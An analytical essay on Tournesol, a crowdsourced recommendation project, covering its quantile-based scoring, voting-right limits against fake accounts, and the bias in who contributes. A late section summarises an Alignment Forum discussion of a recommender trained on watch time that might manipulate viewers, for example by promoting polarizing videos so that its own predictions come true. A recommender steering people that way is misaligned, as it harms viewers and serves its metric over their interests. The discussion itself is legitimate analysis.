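In August 2023, Tournesol still combined contributors' scores with a regularized median, which works like the 2021 calculation with many contributors. Each person pulls the global score towards their own with a force equal to their voting right, whatever the distance between the two scores, and a further term pulls it towards zero. But if a contributor's score is very uncertain, their pull is weaker when the global score is close to it.

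The median can give a high score to a video that almost half of the contributors think harmful, which is a drawback for a recommender. Hoang and colleagues wrote that Tournesol was interested in penalizing polarizing content, and cited Taiwan's experiment with Pol.is, an online tool for finding points of agreement between opposing groups. By the time of the 2024 paper, the software used a regularized 20% quantile instead. Ignoring the regularization, which pulls scores towards zero, contributors with 20% of the voting rights score the video below this level and those with 80% score it above. In effect, contributors who think the score too high are given four times the weight of those who think it too low.

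Suppose that half of the contributors give a video +2 and the rest give it −2, while everyone gives another video +1. The 20% quantile is −2 for the divisive video and +1 for the other, so the divisive one ranks lower. A regularized median would also have ranked it lower in this case, because an even split leaves its score at zero. The difference appears when 60% of contributors give the divisive video +2. Its median is then +2, which beats +1, but its 20% quantile is still −2. (These figures assume enough contributors for the pull towards zero to be negligible.)

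*Solidago* reports a test of this rule on 484 heavily compared videos. Lowering the quantile hurt politicized and polarizing videos most, as intended. The test does not show whether those videos deserved it. An accurate video about vaccines may divide contributors as much as a misleading one, and just over a fifth of the voting rights can be enough to keep its score low.

The change also makes the limit on unverified accounts less protective. In the earlier example of a video with ten contributors at a trust score of 0.8 and 100 unverified accounts, the unverified accounts have 2.8 of the 10.8 voting rights, or 26%. If the ten all like the video and the 100 all dislike it, a median would stay above zero, but the 20% quantile falls below it. With the current settings, unverified accounts can hold more than a fifth of the voting rights on any video that 16 or fewer such trusted contributors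 have compared. That includes the average video, which had appeared in about 11 comparisons by September 2024. On a video with many more trusted contributors, the share of unverified accounts falls towards 9%, and they can do much less damage.

### Why a video needs three contributors

The pull towards zero makes it harder for a few people to promote a video. Tournesol's settings let a contributor with a full voting right move a global score by at most 0.1. The software then converts each score *x* to a displayed score between −100 and 100:

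100*x* / √(1 + *x*²).

| Contributors with a full voting right | Highest possible score | Highest displayed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 28.7 |

The threshold for recommendation is 20, so a video needs at least three contributors. Three may not be enough, since the table gives upper limits.

The same arithmetic also limits what fake accounts can do. If only unverified accounts have compared a video, their voting rights add up to at most 2, however many there are, so they can raise its score to at most 19.6. The protection is weaker if whoever runs the fake accounts has an accomplice with an approved email address. The accomplice and two fake accounts would together have 2.88 voting rights, which raises the maximum score to 27.7. Because the rule is based on the number of accounts, it ensures that three people have judged a video only if each account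 belongs to a different person.

### Tests of the whole procedure

*Solidago* also reports tests of the full procedure on artificial communities of 30 users, each repeated with 100 random seeds. The scores became less accurate as the share of trustworthy users fell. There was also a trade-off between resilience and accuracy, because a tighter limit on each person's influence restrains honest users as well as dishonest ones. The loss of accuracy is greatest on a platform with few contributors, because it has little information to begin with.

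The size of the test is reasonable because thirty users, though a tiny fraction of Tournesol's membership, are more than have judged the average video. Artificial users are less informative about a determined attacker, who could study the published code and choose answers to exploit it. Hoang and colleagues have released the software with set-ups for two experiments, one on resilience and one on bias in engagement, so other researchers can rerun them and add their own attacks.

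The main settings have changed little since the 2024 paper. In June 2026, Tournesol still listed a 20% quantile, a limit of 0.1 on each full voting right, a zero point at 15% and half weight for private judgments. The documentation puts the shift of the zero point before the final scale adjustment, whereas the 2023 version of the paper put it after. This should make little difference, because both orders subtract one number from the scores and divide by another.

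The 2023 version had "security guarantees" in its title, but neither it nor *Solidago* proves a guarantee for the whole procedure. The proofs cover individual steps, such as the limit of 4 on the trust that one person can add by vouching. An attacker can target several steps at once, using vouches to gain voting rights and a place in the group that sets the scale, then using both to influence the final scores. Nobody has proved how much influence such an attack could gain.

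## Whom the ranking represents

Limiting each account's influence doesn't show who holds the accounts. Even if each account belonged to a different honest person, the global scores would reflect only the judgments of people who chose to take part.

### Who takes part

In the founding paper, Hoang and colleagues expected "huge participation imbalances", with young, male, technology-savvy people over-represented. They saw this as a common problem in online projects and cited the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors to judge dilemmas for self-driving cars. In 2024, Hoang and colleagues still suspected large biases among contributors.

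The size of these biases is unknown. In 2021 the platform asked contributors for demographic details, partly to measure the problem, but it did not use the details people gave privately. Tournesol does not appear to have published a breakdown of its contributors by age, gender, country or language. VentureBeat reported in 2022 that the site offered recommendations in English, French and German, but this is more informative about the videos than about the people judging them. No one outside the project appears to have published an analysis of the public dataset either, so the fullest published criticism of who takes part is the project's own.

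VentureBeat raised some general worries about crowdsourcing. People with a cause are more likely to sign up, and others never hear of the project or lack the equipment to join. The article also cited a 2020 paper where an algorithm using a popular set of film ratings gave women less relevant suggestions because men had supplied more of the ratings. Hoang accepted that such biases exist, but argued that crowdsourcing was still a sensible replacement for a system built around engagement. YouTube has the stronger claim to represent the public, since it learns from a vastly larger share of it, but Tournesol asks people a better question.

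Participation is also very uneven among those who do join, and by 2021 a few contributors had supplied most of the comparisons. This is normal online. *Pressing Play on Politics* (2025) found that just over 2% of commenters wrote half of all comments on English-language political channels on YouTube. The founders replied that their scoring method prevented the leading contributors from having "an uncontrollable influence on global scores". That is a fair answer for any single video, but very active contributors also decide which videos get a score at all. In June 2023, the video in second place among English-language uploads of the previous year had 63 comparisons from 20 contributors. If a few of them had compared other videos instead, it might not have appeared near the top.

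YouTube's algorithm also influences which videos people compare, because it influences what they watch. Tournesol's browser extension invites people to compare videos they have just watched and lets them import their YouTube history.

Verifying contributors by email domain narrows the group further, so the project added vouching and gave unverified accounts small voting rights. But Hoang and colleagues proved that a contributor has a trust score above zero only if a chain of vouches connects them to someone with an approved address. This helps security, but people mostly vouch for people they know. A farmer who knows nobody at a university or an international organization would find it harder to gain trust than a student's flatmate would. Vouching may therefore bring in more people without making the group much more varied.

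### When contributors answer different questions

Contributors probably rely on a criterion's name more than its written definition, so two people who agree about a video can still disagree about its score.

This can happen even with the main criterion, whether a video "should be largely recommended". Hoang and colleagues explain that contributors should put themselves "in the algorithm's shoes" and decide which video they would rather include more often in Tournesol's limited recommendation space. A mathematician who loves an advanced lecture on prime numbers might rank it above a good introduction to vaccines because she would like to see more videos like it herself. Another might love the lecture just as much but rank it lower because few viewers could follow it. Correcting for how far each of them tends to move the slider would not help, because they are answering different questions.

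When contributors interpret a criterion differently, the 20% quantile can let the stricter reading decide a video's global score. Suppose a video is factually accurate but leaves most viewers with a false impression. Half the contributors read "reliable and not misleading" as a question about accuracy and give the video 2, while the other half follow the stricter written definition and give it −2. Ignoring the pull towards zero, the global score is −2. This suits a cautious recommender, but the published score doesn't show that contributors disagreed about what the words meant.

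In 2021, Hoang and colleagues were looking into how contributors think, inspired by WeBuildAI, a project in which people involved in a food donation service helped design the algorithm that allocated the food. WeBuildAI participants said in interviews that taking part had improved their ethical judgments and increased their trust in the system. These results are encouraging, though self-reported. The founders also planned to compare contributors' answers on the main criterion with their answers on the optional ones. If one person's recommendations closely followed reliability and another's followed entertainment value, the two would probably be interpreting the main question differently.

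### Giving some people more weight

The most direct remedy for unequal participation is to give more voting rights to people from under-represented groups, as Hoang and colleagues proposed in 2021. In the 2023 version of a later paper, they suggest using the votes of similar contributors to predict how people who do not take part would have voted, and note that this has much the same effect as extra voting rights.

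Suppose a group makes up half the public but only 10 of Tournesol's 100 contributors. For the group to have half the influence, its ten contributors must together count as much as the other 90, so each needs nine times the weight of a contributor outside the group. Anyone who falsely claimed to belong to the group would then get the extra weight too. Hoang and colleagues recognised that this would give malicious contributors a reason to lie, and considered it a serious security concern.

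Recalculating the weights as more people claim membership only partly solves the problem. If ten of the other 90 contributors falsely join the group, it has 20 apparent members, each with a weight of 4, and the remaining 80 people each have a weight of 1. The ten impostors have 25% of the influence, up from 10% under equal weights. The ten real members also have 25%, half of what the remedy was meant to give them.

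Checking what people say about their gender, age or ethnic background would mean asking for proof, on a platform that lets them keep their judgments private because they may fear reprisals. The founders hoped to use personal details without compromising privacy, but left the method to future research.

Reweighting would have a cost even if everyone were honest. Survey statisticians estimate how many equally weighted people a weighted sample is worth by squaring the total weight and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. With ten people at 9 and 90 at 1, this gives

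180² / 900 = 36.

The 100 contributors would provide about as much information as 36 people with equal weights. If the ten were unusual members of their group, the weights would amplify whatever made them unusual. Tournesol would also have to choose a target population, because the adults of France, all YouTube viewers and everyone on Earth would each require different weights.

Giving some people more weight is also difficult in practice because Tournesol's voting rights cannot exceed 1. One person can count nine times as much as another only if the other's right falls to one ninth. If ten people had compared a video and one of them belonged to the under-represented group, their voting rights would add up to at most 2, and the video could not reach the score needed for recommendation under the current settings. The project could change those settings, but that would weaken a protection against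 small groups of attackers.

Hoang and colleagues also suggested letting people delegate their votes to other contributors, because most people are not very active on the platform. This idea, known as liquid democracy, could give occasional users a say on thousands of videos. It might also concentrate influence in a few popular contributors. The people least represented on Tournesol could not delegate, because they have no account.

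Giving experts more weight is easier to justify on questions with a right answer. Hoang and colleagues favoured it for judging the reliability of videos about subjects such as vaccination and climate change, where misconceptions are common. They connected it to Condorcet's jury problem, which concerns how likely a group vote is to be correct. When people judge independently between two options, the best weight for someone who is right with probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so a person who is right 90% of the time should count about 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. Tournesol doesn't know these probabilities. Contributors may one day vouch for one another's degrees, and Hoang and colleagues suggested asking institutions such as Amnesty and the UN's climate panel what their members would recommend, but neither would establish how often an expert is right about a particular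 video.

The last proposal is to separate considered judgments, which the founders call volitions, from instinctive ones. A volition is what someone would prefer to prefer. For example, a person may wish they wanted fewer celebrity videos. Researchers could use the response times and slider movements that the platform recorded. They could also compare answers given only on the main criterion with answers from people who considered all the criteria. The second group might be keener on the project, so comparing the same person's answers in both situations would be better.

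None of these proposals appears to be in use on Tournesol. In 2023, contributors still could not vouch for one another's expertise.

### The public's taste, an informed judgment or a community's view

How much the bias matters depends on what the ranking is supposed to represent. Hoang and colleagues ask who gets to decide what is "good", and point to WeBuildAI's method of modelling each stakeholder's preferences and letting the models vote. A food donation service can identify its stakeholders, but this is harder for a platform with YouTube's reach, whose stakeholders include people who never use it.

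The best argument for representing the whole public is that, as Hoang told VentureBeat, "we all have a stake" in what recommendation algorithms distribute, whether or not we use social media. Tournesol also says it needs "a very large panel of citizens" for its research. On this view, the missing groups are a basic flaw, and reweighting is worth the difficulty. But even a perfect sample would not show what the public enjoys, because people may enjoy videos that they would not recommend to others.

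Before the French presidential election of 2022, Tournesol also invited users to apply its method to the candidates, a subject on which public opinion is easier to check. According to *Tournesol pour l'élection présidentielle* (Space_e_man, 2022), the project offered to show people how its algorithms analysed their preferences. It promised not to show the data to other users and to use it only for research. This restriction was sensible because people could easily have mistaken a public ranking of the candidates by Tournesol's volunteers for an opinion poll.

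An informed judgment need not come from a representative group. A medical panel, for example, isn't expected to have the same mix of ages and occupations as the country it advises. *Tournesol (English)*, a discussion community run by the platform's users, describes the aim as identifying "top videos of public utility", which fits the demanding definitions of the criteria and the interest in expertise. If contributors watch carefully and know the subject, a small group could serve viewers better than a large one. But Tournesol selects people for being identifiable and willing, and neither quality makes someone a good judge of a video about nutrition. To support treating the scores as informed judgments, researchers would have to compare them with independent expert assessments in each subject.

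In the third reading, the ranking is the view of a community that people may choose to follow, as they might follow a magazine. The community owes its readers openness about who contributes and how it calculates the scores, but it doesn't have to resemble them. *Assurer nos libertés à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), from France's national digital council (CNNum), makes a broader case for this approach. It argues that many different recommendation systems could restore media pluralism online, where platforms' financial interests now govern how information circulates. It supports "unbundling" social networks so that outside organizations could provide services such as recommendation. A group that disliked Tournesol's choices could then follow or build another recommender.

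The third reading fits the available evidence best. It is also more modest than the founders' ambition to persuade large companies to use the scores. If YouTube applied the scores to everyone, viewers would no longer be choosing this community, and they could reasonably ask whether its members were either representative or well informed.

### Would the data help to align YouTube's algorithm?

The early post that reported Hoang's worry about YouTube's algorithm becoming an artificial general intelligence also appeared on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems follow human intentions. The post argued that the worry was worth discussing because YouTube had a financial incentive to improve the algorithm, a huge supply of videos to train it on and Google's resources to pay for it. It also raised the concern that an algorithm rewarded for watch time might learn to make its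 own predictions come true. For example, it could create a larger audience for polarizing political videos by recommending them.

Commenters were doubtful. One argued that a much larger model would cost too much to run. If the current model's running costs were already within a factor of ten of the revenue it generated, a model 100 times larger might need about 30 times the revenue. The commenter became less sure while writing out the calculation, because language models had improved greatly with a similar increase in size. Another objection, which the post's author accepted, was that a company trying to build general intelligence would get there long before YouTube did. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are general-purpose models, which supports that objection.

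A third objection was that training an algorithm only to predict past data does little to push it toward making its predictions come true. The author accepted this and replied that the danger came from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. Researchers had tried such a recommendation method on YouTube, though outsiders could not tell whether the site's main algorithm used one.

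The post's other argument, that researchers could use the dataset to test ways of teaching values to machines, has held up better. Real data would include mistaken and malicious judgments, which could make the tests more realistic. One reader questioned the quality of such judgments, citing customers who leave a one-star review because the product has not arrived. The reader proposed adding a button for disputing other people's ratings and giving more weight to contributors who explained their own. The project replied that its algorithms were not final and that it might ask for a comment from anyone claiming the highest level of confidence.

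The discussion paid little attention to whose values an algorithm would learn. The post described the data as judgments by experts, but anyone can contribute, and Tournesol does not weight people by expertise. An algorithm trained successfully on the data would learn the preferences of Tournesol's contributors, including any bias that results from who contributes.

### Does Tournesol change what people watch?

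By August 2023, Tournesol's recommendations were reaching more than 7,000 users through its website and browser extensions. No published study appears to have measured how far daily use changes what people watch. Hoang and colleagues wrote that experiments should determine this, and in 2024 they still listed it as future research.

The extension would make an experiment fairly simple. With consent, researchers could show Tournesol's recommendations to a random half of the extension's users and compare what the two groups watched over several months. They would need to count whole viewing histories as well as clicks on the recommendations, because someone might click on a recommended video that they would have found anyway. The result would apply to people who chose to install the extension, who may already like the kind of video it recommends. To estimate the effect on YouTube's wider audience,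 researchers would also have to recruit people with no prior interest in Tournesol.
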